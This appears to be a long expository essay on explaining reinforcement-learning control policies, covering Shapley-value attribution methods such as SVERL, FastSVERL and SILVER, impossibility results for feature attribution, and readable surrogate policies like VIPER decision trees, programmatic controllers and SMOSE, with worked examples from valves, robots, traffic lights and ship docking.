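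A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known, rather than following a single path from a baseline. The method comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so all three have the same Shapley value, one third.

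For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let $v(C)$ be the action we would expect if we knew only the inputs in the set $C$. Take each possible order of the $n$ inputs in turn, and let $B$ be the set of inputs that come before input $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}}\bigl[\,v(B\text{ and }i)-v(B)\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected action when input $i$ is added to the inputs already known. Dividing the sum by $n!$, the number of possible orders of the inputs, gives the average change over all orders.

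Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties. The scores add up to the difference between the action with all inputs known and the action with none known. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an input that never contributes gets zero. If a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its scores are the same mixture of theirs. The scores are in the units of the action, so the inputs' own units don't matter. A robot with 12 actions needs a separate set of scores for each.

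Take a cooling valve whose opening depends on two thermometers:

$$a=2x_1+x_2$$

Each $x$ is a deviation from its thermometer's average, so both have a mean of zero. At the moment we want to explain, both equal 1 and the action is 3.

Suppose first that the thermometers vary independently. The expected action is 0 if we know neither reading, 2 if we know only $x_1$, 1 if we know only $x_2$, and 3 if we know both. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected action from 0 to 2, and learning it second raises it from 1 to 3. The increase is 2 in both cases, so $x_1$ gets a score of 2. The same steps give $x_2$ a score of 1. These scores match the coefficients in the formula.

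### When the inputs move together

Now suppose the thermometers always agree. If either one reads 1, the other must too, so knowing either reading gives an expected action of 3. Whichever thermometer comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 1.5, even though the policy still gives twice as much weight to $x_1$.

These scores use conditional expectations, which fill in an unknown input with values that fit the known ones. The alternative, a marginal expectation, draws the unknown input from all its recorded values, regardless of the known inputs. Marginal scores stay at 2 and 1 even if the thermometers always give the same reading.

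Each choice has a drawback. Calculating marginal scores requires evaluating the policy with one thermometer at 1 and the other at, say, −2, which never happens in the plant. This causes no problem if the policy is a simple sum, but a neural network that has only received matching readings could output almost anything, and that output would affect the scores.

Conditional scores can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. If the valve's rule were $a=x_1$ and the thermometers still gave the same reading, each thermometer would score 0.5. Beechey and colleagues discuss a function of this kind. They mostly use conditional expectations, but note that other researchers argue marginal ones are better because an unused input always scores zero.

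Causal Shapley values account for which inputs affect which others. Suppose the first thermometer is upstream of the second in an airstream. Heating the air at the first also heats it at the second, so setting $x_1$ to 1 brings the action to 3. Heating the air only at the second leaves $x_1$ at its average, so the action is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 2.5 for the first thermometer and 0.5 for the second.

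| How the program fills in an unknown input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: from all recorded values | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional: from values that fit the known reading | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal: from what the known reading would bring about | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In 2022, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas compared causal with marginal Shapley values for a deep reinforcement learning policy that moves a lever with a robot arm. Many of the measurements change together because the arm's joints determine where the gripper is and the gripper pushes the lever. People who build a machine can usually write down this kind of causal order, but doing so may be harder for a patient's laboratory values.

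Which of the three rows is correct depends on the purpose. An engineer asking what would happen if one thermometer failed while the air temperature stayed the same needs the marginal view, since only one input would change. Someone choosing which reading to put on an operator's display may prefer the conditional view, because it measures how much each reading helps predict the next action. The same choice arises for the hip and knee of a robot that walks only on flat ground, so a chart of Shapley values for its joints means little unless the caption names the method.

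### Explaining the action, the forecast or the result

Using Shapley values also requires choosing a quantity to divide among the inputs. Earlier work applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to policies for traffic signals, drones and docking ships. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) judge these uses incorrect or incomplete, because SHAP's approximations assume independent inputs and the earlier studies had not worked out what the scores mean for an agent whose actions affect its later rewards. They include the lever study in their list, but the criticism seems less apt there because a causal score is one way to avoid assuming independence.

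SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework by Beechey and colleagues, separates three things that an input can contribute to. Their 2025 paper calls these behaviour (the action), predictions (such as the value function's estimate of the return) and outcomes (the return the agent actually earns). They give the example of a car that turns right because of a road sign, at a junction where the left and right routes to the destination are equally short. The sign should get a large score for the action and a score of zero for the length of the journey.

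A small grid shows how scores for the value function can mislead. An agent on one of four squares, in two rows of two, has to go north to reach the goal. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the value is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper. If the agent's position is unknown, the expected value is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row gets a score of −0.5. But the best action is north on every square, so an agent that didn't know its row would perform just as well.

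An input can also score zero even though the choice of action depends on it. In noughts and crosses, the best player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function is zero in every position and every square scores zero. Yet when the opponent has two in a row, the player blocks because of those two squares and would lose without seeing them.

To score performance, SVERL measures the return when the agent can use only the inputs in $C$ in the state under study. There, the agent averages what the original policy does across all states that match those inputs, weighted by how often the policy visits them. In all other states, it follows the original policy. The Shapley formula then divides the difference in return among the inputs.

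These scores can be negative. In a standard test problem, a taxi has to collect a passenger before driving to a destination. Knowing the destination had a negative score before the pick-up, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to head for the destination too early. Scores for the action alone would show that the destination affects the steering, but not that this effect is harmful.

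The distinction between explaining a value estimate and explaining an action matters in power-grid emergency control, where a controller may disconnect some customers to stop the voltage from collapsing. Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to this problem in 2020 and 2021. Beechey and colleagues list that work among studies that scored inputs by their effect on the state-value function. If so, the scores show which grid measurements raise or lower the network's estimate of future reward. They don't show why the controller disconnected a particular load, which a grid operator would probably want to know after a blackout.

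SVERL's tests used grids, the taxi and a small game of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. Readers can work out the right answer in most of these, which makes them good tests of the definitions, but they don't show how well the method would work on a robot.

### The cost of trying every combination

An exact Shapley calculation uses every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and the 64 inputs of Yu and colleagues' robot have about 18 billion billion. For each subset, SVERL must also average over all matching states.

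*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network receives a state with some inputs replaced by a placeholder and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities. It can't recover them exactly from partial information, so minimizing the training error moves its predictions towards their average, which is the $v(C)$ in the Shapley formula. Another network learns to output all the Shapley values for a state at once. Its training penalizes it when the scores of the inputs in a randomly chosen subset don't add up to the change in $v$. A final correction makes the full set of scores add up exactly.

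Scoring performance needs one more network, which estimates the return for each combination of a state and a set of known inputs. Errors in one network carry over into the next.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the estimates on a version of the code-breaking game *Mastermind* with eight inputs and 53 states, small enough for an exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network. In further tests, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs.

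The Shapley network settled after 710,000 to 780,000 updates in versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. These runs show that training is stable and takes a manageable amount of computation, but they can't confirm that the scores are right, because nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size. The scores looked sensible in one example, where the policy's recent guesses had the most influence on its next guess and the empty rows of the board had almost none.

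A simpler version drops the network that predicts $v(C)$. For each subset, it picks one state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's action there as a rough estimate of $v(C)$. The errors average out over many updates. In the small game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of $v$.

Sensor data make that shortcut harder. Many states in *Mastermind* share the same first guess, but two moments in a robot's recordings almost never share the same hip angle to several decimal places, so a program would need a model of which readings occur together. Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous states as a challenge for this reason. Their theory covers continuous actions, but they tested only discrete ones and have not yet studied whether the scores help anyone.

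### A compressed-air plant

Attribution for a plant can begin with methods that need less computation. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* combines three of them to examine a policy that runs several air compressors in a simulation. The reward penalizes electricity use, pressure above a reference level and switching compressors on and off too often. The policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the controller installed in the real plant.

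One method feeds the policy artificial situations, such as a fixed tank pressure with a steadily rising demand forecast, and records when it would start another compressor. Some are deliberately extreme and never occurred in training. A second method averages the size of the gradient for each input over many states. The engineers used the third, SHAP, to rank the inputs on average, plot an input's score against its value, and break down single decisions.

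System pressure and the demand forecast dominated the policy's decisions, and the inputs that describe individual compressors mattered less. This ranking is plausible, since pressure and demand largely determine how much air the plant needs. But plausibility is weaker support than Yu and colleagues' retraining, because an engineer would have expected the same ranking from almost any competent controller. The artificial situations are more informative, because if the policy starts a compressor when only the forecast rises, it responds to the forecast regardless of the ranking.

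The network also has a memory of earlier readings. If this memory influences the action, scoring only the current readings will miss part of the explanation.

### Turning scores into a rule

Shapley values explain one decision at a time, and even many such explanations don't let an operator predict what the policy will do next. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) try to derive a rule from them. Their method, SILVER, calculates the Shapley values of all inputs in many recorded states and groups states with similar values, with one group per action. It then looks for states on the border between two groups, where the policy should be close to switching between the two actions, and fits a linear equation to them.

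They tried it on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole by moving left or right. For one of three trained policies, the rule was to push left if

$$-0.5x-0.687\dot{x}-1.09\theta-\dot{\theta}-0.018>0$$

and otherwise to push right. Here $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. An engineer can follow this: if the pole leans or falls to the right, the left side becomes negative and the cart moves right to get under it. The rules for all three policies earned the maximum reward of 500 in ten trials.

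In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, two of the rules did better than the networks they came from and the third did slightly worse. One of the successful rules pushes the car left when $0.35x-\dot{x}-0.3>0$. In the standard version of the task, position $x$ runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity $\dot{x}$ from −0.07 to 0.07, so the inequality is never true and the car would always push right and never get up the hill. Li and colleagues presumably rescaled the inputs for this policy. Without the scale, a reader can't work out when the rule pushes the car left.

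SILVER assumes that the inputs are well-defined features and that there are only two actions, as Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. With more actions, a state can lie near several groups, and its distance from them no longer determines what the policy would do. Qian and colleagues therefore labeled each border state with the action the original policy would take there. They applied this method to two Atari games, after a network had reduced the screen to 16 numbers. *Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and so 36 pairs of groups, which gave them only 36 border states from which to learn a rule.

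The successor, ReShap, by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), fits a decision tree or a regression equation to all the states and actions from 1,000 recorded runs of the policy, instead of using border states. Shapley values still describe which inputs matter, but they no longer help choose the data or build the rule. On CartPole, ReShap's equations performed about as well as SILVER's. This suggests the Shapley step was not what made SILVER's rules work, at least on a task as simple as balancing a pole.

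Qian and colleagues compared the rules with the original policies by the reward they earned. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the trees almost exactly matched two of the policies, and the third was trivial to imitate because it always took the same action. In LunarLander, where a craft has to land softly, the tree imitating the best policy kept 81.8 per cent of that policy's reward, and a logistic regression kept 99.1 per cent. Ordinary linear regression crashed the lander. It predicts the action's number, and the left, main and right engines are numbered 1, 2 and 3, so it chooses the main engine for a state halfway between left and right. Beechey and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that averaging discrete actions makes no sense, and Shapley scores for an action's number have the same defect.

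Agreement with the original policy predicted reward poorly. When imitating a weaker LunarLander policy, the tree chose the same action in 78 per cent of states but earned 45.6 per cent of that policy's reward. Logistic regression chose the same action in 73 per cent of states and earned almost twice the policy's reward.

The assumption of well-defined features was harder to drop. A branch of the LunarLander tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending fast enough and not rotating much to one side. A branch of the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Both rules are short, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using vision-language models to find meaningful features.

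In their human study, fifty people received the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree with nameless features and four sets of feature values. They worked out which action the tree would choose for each set and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But a person can answer all four questions by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the features mean. The questions also include values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. These values fit the tree in the 2025 paper, which splits on those features, rather than the tree that ReShap produces. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people understand ReShap's policies, and a test with LunarLander's physical quantities would have been more relevant to control.

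### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Readers may not be able to answer their question from a score, even if it is calculated correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

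A valve with one input shows the problem. The valve's opening is 0 at the baseline reading of 0 and 1 at the current reading of 1, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1. One policy might open the valve steadily between the two readings, while another might open it to 2 at a reading of 0.5 and then start closing it. Both policies get the same score, but if the reading rises a little further, the first opens the valve more and the second closes it more. A third policy could open the valve and bring it back to 0 by the time the reading reaches 1. Its score would be zero, even though the opening is still changing rapidly with the reading.

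Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. A user must decide from the scores which of two behaviours the model has near the current input, such as whether the output rises or falls when the input increases. The researchers judge the user's decision rule by its worst performance over all models with each behaviour. If the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, no rule based on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem requires continuous inputs and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and most control problems meet both conditions.

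The theorem concerns the worst possible network, which training may not produce. A smooth controller may well have no hidden peaks between the baseline and the current reading, and for a purely linear policy the scores do reveal the behaviour. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods also failed on average for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. None of this involved control policies, so how often the scores mislead there is still unknown. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Yu and colleagues' ranking, because their absolute values and cut-off mean that the scores no longer sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Their scores still depend on the model's output all the way from the baseline, which is why they mislead in the valve example.

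The practical response is to define a specific question and test the policy directly. An engineer who wants to know whether the valve opens further when the reading rises from 1 to 1.5 can feed the policy both readings and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues find that repeated queries of this kind can outperform elaborate attribution methods. Control policies suit this approach because they usually run in a fraction of a second. The artificial situations in the compressed-air study are examples of such tests.

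Correlated inputs are also a problem for direct tests. If an engineer raises one thermometer's reading but not its neighbour's, the policy may receive a combination it has never received before. The engineer needs to change one reading to simulate a faulty sensor, or both to simulate a warmer room. These tests also show only the policy's action, so finding out how the plant responds requires a simulator or a trial.

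A ranking is still useful for deciding what to test first, because 64 inputs allow far too many tests to run them all. Foot contact would be a good candidate in Yu and colleagues' robot. Someone could freeze those four signals in the original trotting policy, leave the other 60 inputs and the clock running, and see whether the robot stumbles.

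## Replacing the network with trees, equations and programs

An engineer who freezes a robot's foot sensors can answer one question about its policy, but may have hundreds more. If the policy were a short set of rules, the engineer could answer many of those questions by reading it. Researchers can obtain such a policy by training a network and fitting a readable surrogate policy to its choices, or by training the readable policy directly with reinforcement learning. Direct training avoids errors in copying the network, but it is often harder because the usual training methods depend on small, smooth adjustments, and changing one rule can change the behaviour abruptly.

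The most common readable form is a decision tree. It starts with a yes-or-no question about one input, such as whether a pole leans more than one degree to the right. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions and actions are called nodes, and the action nodes are called leaves.

### Imitating a network with a tree

The obvious way to fit a tree is to record the network at work and train the tree to predict its actions. The trouble is that the tree soon makes a small mistake, reaches a state that the network never visited, and has no example of how to recover. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that lets the tree act and has the network correct it. VIPER repeats four steps:

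1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network acts instead.
2. Look up the action that the network would take in each of those states, and add the results to all the earlier data.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard tree-learning program.

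For the game *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues went through these steps 80 times, with ten recorded runs each time, and kept the best tree.

The third step distinguishes VIPER from earlier imitation methods. It picks each state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return if the network stays in control and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. Suppose a delivery robot can only go forward or stop. In a corridor, the Q values are 10 for going forward and 9.8 for stopping, because a pause costs little. At the top of a staircase, they are 0 for going forward and 10 for stopping. If 98 of 100 recorded states are in the corridor, a tree that always goes forward agrees with the network 98 per cent of the time and falls down the stairs.

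VIPER gives each corridor state a weight of 0.2 and each state at the top of the stairs a weight of 10. The 98 corridor states total 19.6 and the two staircase states total 20, so about half of the new training set comes from the staircase states. A tree that always goes forward would be wrong on about half of the training examples.

Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which one policy agrees with the expert in all but one of the states it visits and receives no reward, while another disagrees in all but one and receives nearly the maximum.

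The weighting also makes trees smaller, since they don't use nodes for choices that hardly matter. A tree that played *Pong* perfectly needed 769 nodes with VIPER's weighting and 7,967 without it. A VIPER tree that scored 20 out of a possible 21 needed only 127. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

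The weights depend on the worst action even if no sensible tree would choose it, so a state may get a high weight when the plausible actions are equally good. They also rely on the network's Q values, which are likely to be least accurate in states that the network rarely visited in training.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. Each leaf covers a flat-sided region of states that a few inequalities can describe. If the physics is also simple enough, the question of whether the pole can ever fall becomes a long list of inequalities. A solver can then search for numbers that satisfy all of them, and if there are none, the pole can't fall.

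In a test on cart-pole, the policy had to move the cart to the right and keep the pole upright. A tree with one question and two actions earned the maximum reward of 200, and the solver proved it safe in 1.5 seconds. The proof covers the first ten time steps, from starting states in which each of the four measurements is within 0.05 of zero. It uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is good as long as the pole stays nearly upright.

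A control engineer would also want to know whether the system is stable, meaning it settles back to rest after a small push. Neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to train another one on a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion. They proved that this tree, which has linear formulas in its leaves, is stable within about 0.03 of the balanced position, again for an approximation of the physics.

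### Programs and equations

A program can express rules such as "speed up until the engine reaches this level", which are hard to express in a tree that tests one reading at a time. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. An engineer first writes a template for the program, called a sketch. The sketch for the racing car allowed if-then rules that switch between PID controllers, a type of controller that engineers have used for decades. The search then fills in the conditions and the numbers, and favours programs that act like a trained network.

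One resulting program sets the car's acceleration to

$$a_t = 3.97\,(g-r_t)+0.01\sum_{k=0}^{4}(g-r_{t-k})+48.79\,(r_{t-1}-r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the current engine speed on the simulator's scale and $g$ is a target. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, on a scale where the edges of the track are at −1 and 1, and 0.40 otherwise. The first term speeds the car up when the engine is below its target, the second corrects an error that persists over five readings, and the third resists sudden changes. The program received 29 sensors and uses two.

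The program was easier to read than the network but slower. On the easier of two tracks it took 61.6 seconds a lap, 13 per cent longer than the network's 54.3, and on the harder track it was 45 per cent slower. But it completed laps on four new tracks, where the network always crashed, and it coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors the program uses each failed at random half the time, it drove 1,477 metres on the harder track before crashing, while the network drove 71.

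Seven years later, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, offered a simpler explanation for the results on new tracks: the program drove more slowly. They trained networks with a reward that put less value on speed. Training was unreliable. On the harder track, only four of 15 attempts produced a network that learned to finish, but all four networks also completed both new tracks that went with it. On the easier track, 13 of 30 attempts succeeded, and about 70 to 75 per cent of those networks completed each new track. These results undermine the claim that a program transfers better because it is a program.

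Symbolic regression requires less of a template. It searches for a formula built from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition or sine. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) describes the usual search method, genetic programming, which evolves a population of candidate formulas to match the data more closely. *S-REINFORCE* fits its formulas to a network's action probabilities while the network trains. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network that writes the formulas, and proposed later applying the method to control policies, which Landajuela and colleagues did in 2021. Harder tasks tend to need longer formulas, as *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observed on video games.

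### Eight linear experts for a robot

Most of this early work used tasks with few inputs. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to a network that controls HalfCheetah, the simulated runner with 17 inputs and six motors. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, only 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace any one decision through such a tree but can't work through the whole tree.

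*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tree with eight "experts", each a set of linear equations that turns the robot's measurements into motor torques. A router, also linear, gives each expert a score, and the expert with the highest score controls the robot for that time step. Reinforcement learning trains the experts and router together, without a network to imitate. The networks in the table are therefore separate policies, trained with the same algorithm (soft actor-critic) for comparison.

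| Simulated task | SMOSE reward | Large network's reward | Adjustable numbers, SMOSE | Adjustable numbers, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 4,224 | 4,358 | 1,872 | 73,484 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,816 | 2,636 | 672 | 70,406 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,255 | 3,808 | 77,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 11,810 | 1,872 | 73,484 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | −5.5 | −3.8 | 480 | 69,892 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 69 | 360 | 69,124 |

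SMOSE kept about 97 per cent of the network's reward on Walker2D and beat the network on Hopper, but lost almost 40 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, readable programs that an earlier study produced with genetic programming earned about 280, far more than SMOSE or any of the networks. The effect of using a readable policy on reward therefore varies a great deal from task to task.

Whether people can understand 1,872 numbers is another matter. Vincze and colleagues interpret their best policy for the Reacher arm in detail. One of its experts is roughly

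$$\tau_1 = 3.6\,x_T-2.2\,\Delta x,\qquad \tau_2=4.4\,\Delta y$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the torques at the two joints, $x_T$ is the target's horizontal coordinate, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's. They read the first equation as steering towards the target and the second as pushing away from it along the vertical axis. But the direction in which a torque moves the fingertip depends on how the arm is bent, so a reader has to work out the arm's position before deciding what either equation does.

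Even careful readers can make mistakes when interpreting a policy. Vincze and colleagues write that another expert's second torque rises with $\Delta x$ and falls with $\Delta y$, but their own plot of the weights shows the opposite sign for both terms.

### A variable that makes the tree smaller

An engineer can also make a tree shorter by giving it a better input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, does this for an inverted pendulum, which is much the same task as cart-pole. The network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$. The right push depends on $\theta$ and $\omega$ together, since a pole that leans right but is already swinging back may need no push.

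On a chart of angle against angular speed, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is therefore a diagonal line. A tree that asks about one input at a time can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase of many small steps. The project adds an input called pole urgency,

$$u=\theta+K_d\,\omega$$

where $K_d$ is a constant. A single question about $u$ draws the whole diagonal. With this input, a tree at most seven questions deep balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 tests, as the network had.

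The network and the tree score equally but behave differently. The network pushes smoothly, while the tree chooses from a limited set of forces and switches rapidly between pushing left and right. The project suggests smoothing the tree's output because this chattering could cause severe wear on real machinery. It also reports that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians and stays within the failure limit of 0.209 radians. These can't both be true, so its claim to have proved stability needs checking.

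### Traffic lights

Traffic engineers already count cars and measure queues, so traffic signal policies start with readable inputs. In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019) simulated a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. For each traffic movement, the policy receives the number of stopped vehicles, their total and average waiting time, the number of approaching vehicles, their average speed, and the average queue per lane. It scores each compatible pair of movements and gives the green light to the highest-scoring pair.

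Ault and colleagues require each score to be monotonic, so if a longer queue raises it at one moment, a longer queue can never lower it at another. They illustrate this with a simplified junction where westbound traffic has the green light and scores 22.5, while eastbound traffic scores 19.3. Cars are waiting to turn left from the eastbound road, but the light doesn't change, mainly because other cars are approaching fast in the westbound left-turn lane. If the eastbound turning lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can raise the weight on the queue. The queue currently contributes 5.3 points, so raising its weight by just over 60 per cent would switch the light.

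The full policy has 352 adjustable numbers. A readable function couldn't learn a reasonable policy by trial and error on its own, so Ault and colleagues trained one alongside a neural network. The readable policy controls the traffic lights from the first day, while the network learns Q values and the readable policy learns to pick the action the network rates highest. The readable policy cut delays by up to 19.4 per cent compared with the standard type of controller, which responds to vehicle detectors.

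The network did even better than the readable policy. But a slow evolutionary search, using the equivalent of more than ten years of simulated traffic, found values for the readable policy's 352 parameters that made it competitive with the network. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how hard the readable policy is to train rather than from its form.

Later work on traffic signals uses several other forms. π-Light writes policies as programs for signal controllers with limited computing resources, and *SymLight* (2025) uses symbolic formulas. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) derives programs from trained controllers. *SignalClaw* (2026) has a language model write and improve readable control rules, but acknowledges that reinforcement learning still accounts better for delayed effects. It suggests adding rules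 that look ahead, such as one that clears a queue now because it would otherwise block the previous junction in 30 seconds.

### Ships, computer networks and highways

Docking a ship involves more interacting inputs. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) studied a network that docks a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) followed up on this work in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*. The network's nine inputs describe the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, its three velocities, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and whether the vessel has hit anything. The network controls the force of three thrusters and the angle of two.

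The surrogate is a linear model tree, in which each leaf holds a linear formula for every control instead of a fixed action. The first tree had 681 leaves. In the follow-up, Gjærum and colleagues made the trees test position first, then obstacles, then speed, as a ship's guidance system would. The resulting trees had 100 and 312 leaves, with related tests close together. The smaller one still contains about 4,500 coefficients if every formula uses all the inputs except the collision signal.

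The network still steers the vessel, so adding the tree doesn't reduce performance. The tree runs alongside it and multiplies each input's value by its coefficient in the current leaf to calculate how much that input contributed. For the crew, Gjærum and colleagues combine these contributions into scores for distance, speed, obstacle and heading. The calculation leaves out the tests that led to the leaf, which they acknowledge probably matter. The calculated contribution of distance also shrinks towards zero as the vessel reaches the berth, even if the network is still responding to small changes in distance.

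*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes Metis, which converts learned policies for managing traffic in computer networks into decision trees. One of these policies, Pensieve, chooses the quality of streamed video from measurements such as recent download speeds and the amount of video already buffered. Metis's developers used the tree to find and fix a problem in Pensieve. They report that operators can also deploy such trees in place of the original policies, which reduces computation.

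*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracts separate rules from a highway-driving network instead of a complete policy. The network receives seven properties, such as relative position, for each of the ten nearest vehicles. Its method, LEGIBLE, divides each property into ten ranges and looks for rules about what the network does or avoids. It keeps a rule only if it is at least 90 per cent accurate and applies in at least 1 per cent of situations. This left about 20 to 120 rules per policy.

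LEGIBLE then extends the rules by symmetry. If the network avoids moving left when a car is close on the left, it should also avoid moving right when a car is close on the right. Tappler and colleagues force the network to follow each extended rule and measure the reward. If the reward rises, they have found a situation where the network failed to apply a rule it follows elsewhere.

Combining the most useful rules raised the average reward from 41.7 to 110.4 on one highway task and from 361 to 777 on a roundabout, but only from 11.5 to 12.7 at an intersection. Training the networks for twice as long helped less, giving average rewards of 68.9 on the highway and 499 on the roundabout. On three of the five driving tasks, randomly assembled rules of similar length improved the network more often than the symmetric ones did, so symmetry may explain only part of the improvement.

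### Who supplied the variables

The case for readable policies is strongest for the smallest ones, but nearly all of those rely on input variables or a program sketch that an engineer supplied. The pendulum tree depends on pole urgency, and the traffic policy on queue lengths and waiting times. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch, their search found no program that could finish a lap. Even the *Pong* tree received the ball's position and speed rather than the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider such inputs acceptable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model in those terms anyway.

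A short tree explains little if its inputs aren't readable, as with the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree whose features had no names. The hip and knee angles in the earlier leg example have clear names, but a tree would need many tests on them to express "the foot is on the ground". Some researchers avoid enormous trees by fitting a small one to each neuron, but these trees still test the same inputs.

Good input variables can help a network as much as they help a program. Rajabpour and colleagues gave networks the same few observations that programs had received in a set of grid puzzles. After training on small grids, these networks solved four of five puzzles perfectly on 100-by-100 grids, whereas networks that received the whole grid scored almost zero. Some advantages that researchers have credited to readable policies may therefore come from the inputs.

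I still count the engineer's work in favour of these methods, because someone who can define pole urgency has learned something about the task. But because of that work, a shallow tree's success on a pendulum is weak evidence that a walking robot's policy could be equally simple.

### Rare disagreements

A surrogate can match a network almost everywhere and still mislead. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and the surrogate agrees with 99.9 per cent of them, the two differ about once every 20 seconds. The average doesn't show whether this happens on level ground or at the top of the stairs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of rule sets that need no human subjects, including how often the rules match the agent's behaviour. This match rate has the same limitation unless it is broken down by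 situation.

Bastani and colleagues came across such a case in a simplified version of *Pong*, where the player bounces a ball off the walls. Their tree had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly. The solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle would wobble and miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position, so an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly predicted a failure. It would be worse to make the reverse error, where the tree is safe and the network isn't.

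### Using the readable policy itself

Someone who wants a safe controller can deploy the tree instead of the network. The tree's fidelity to the network then no longer matters, because the tree runs the machine. Vincze and colleagues similarly argue for readable policies because small differences between a network and its approximation can grow as they lead to different states.

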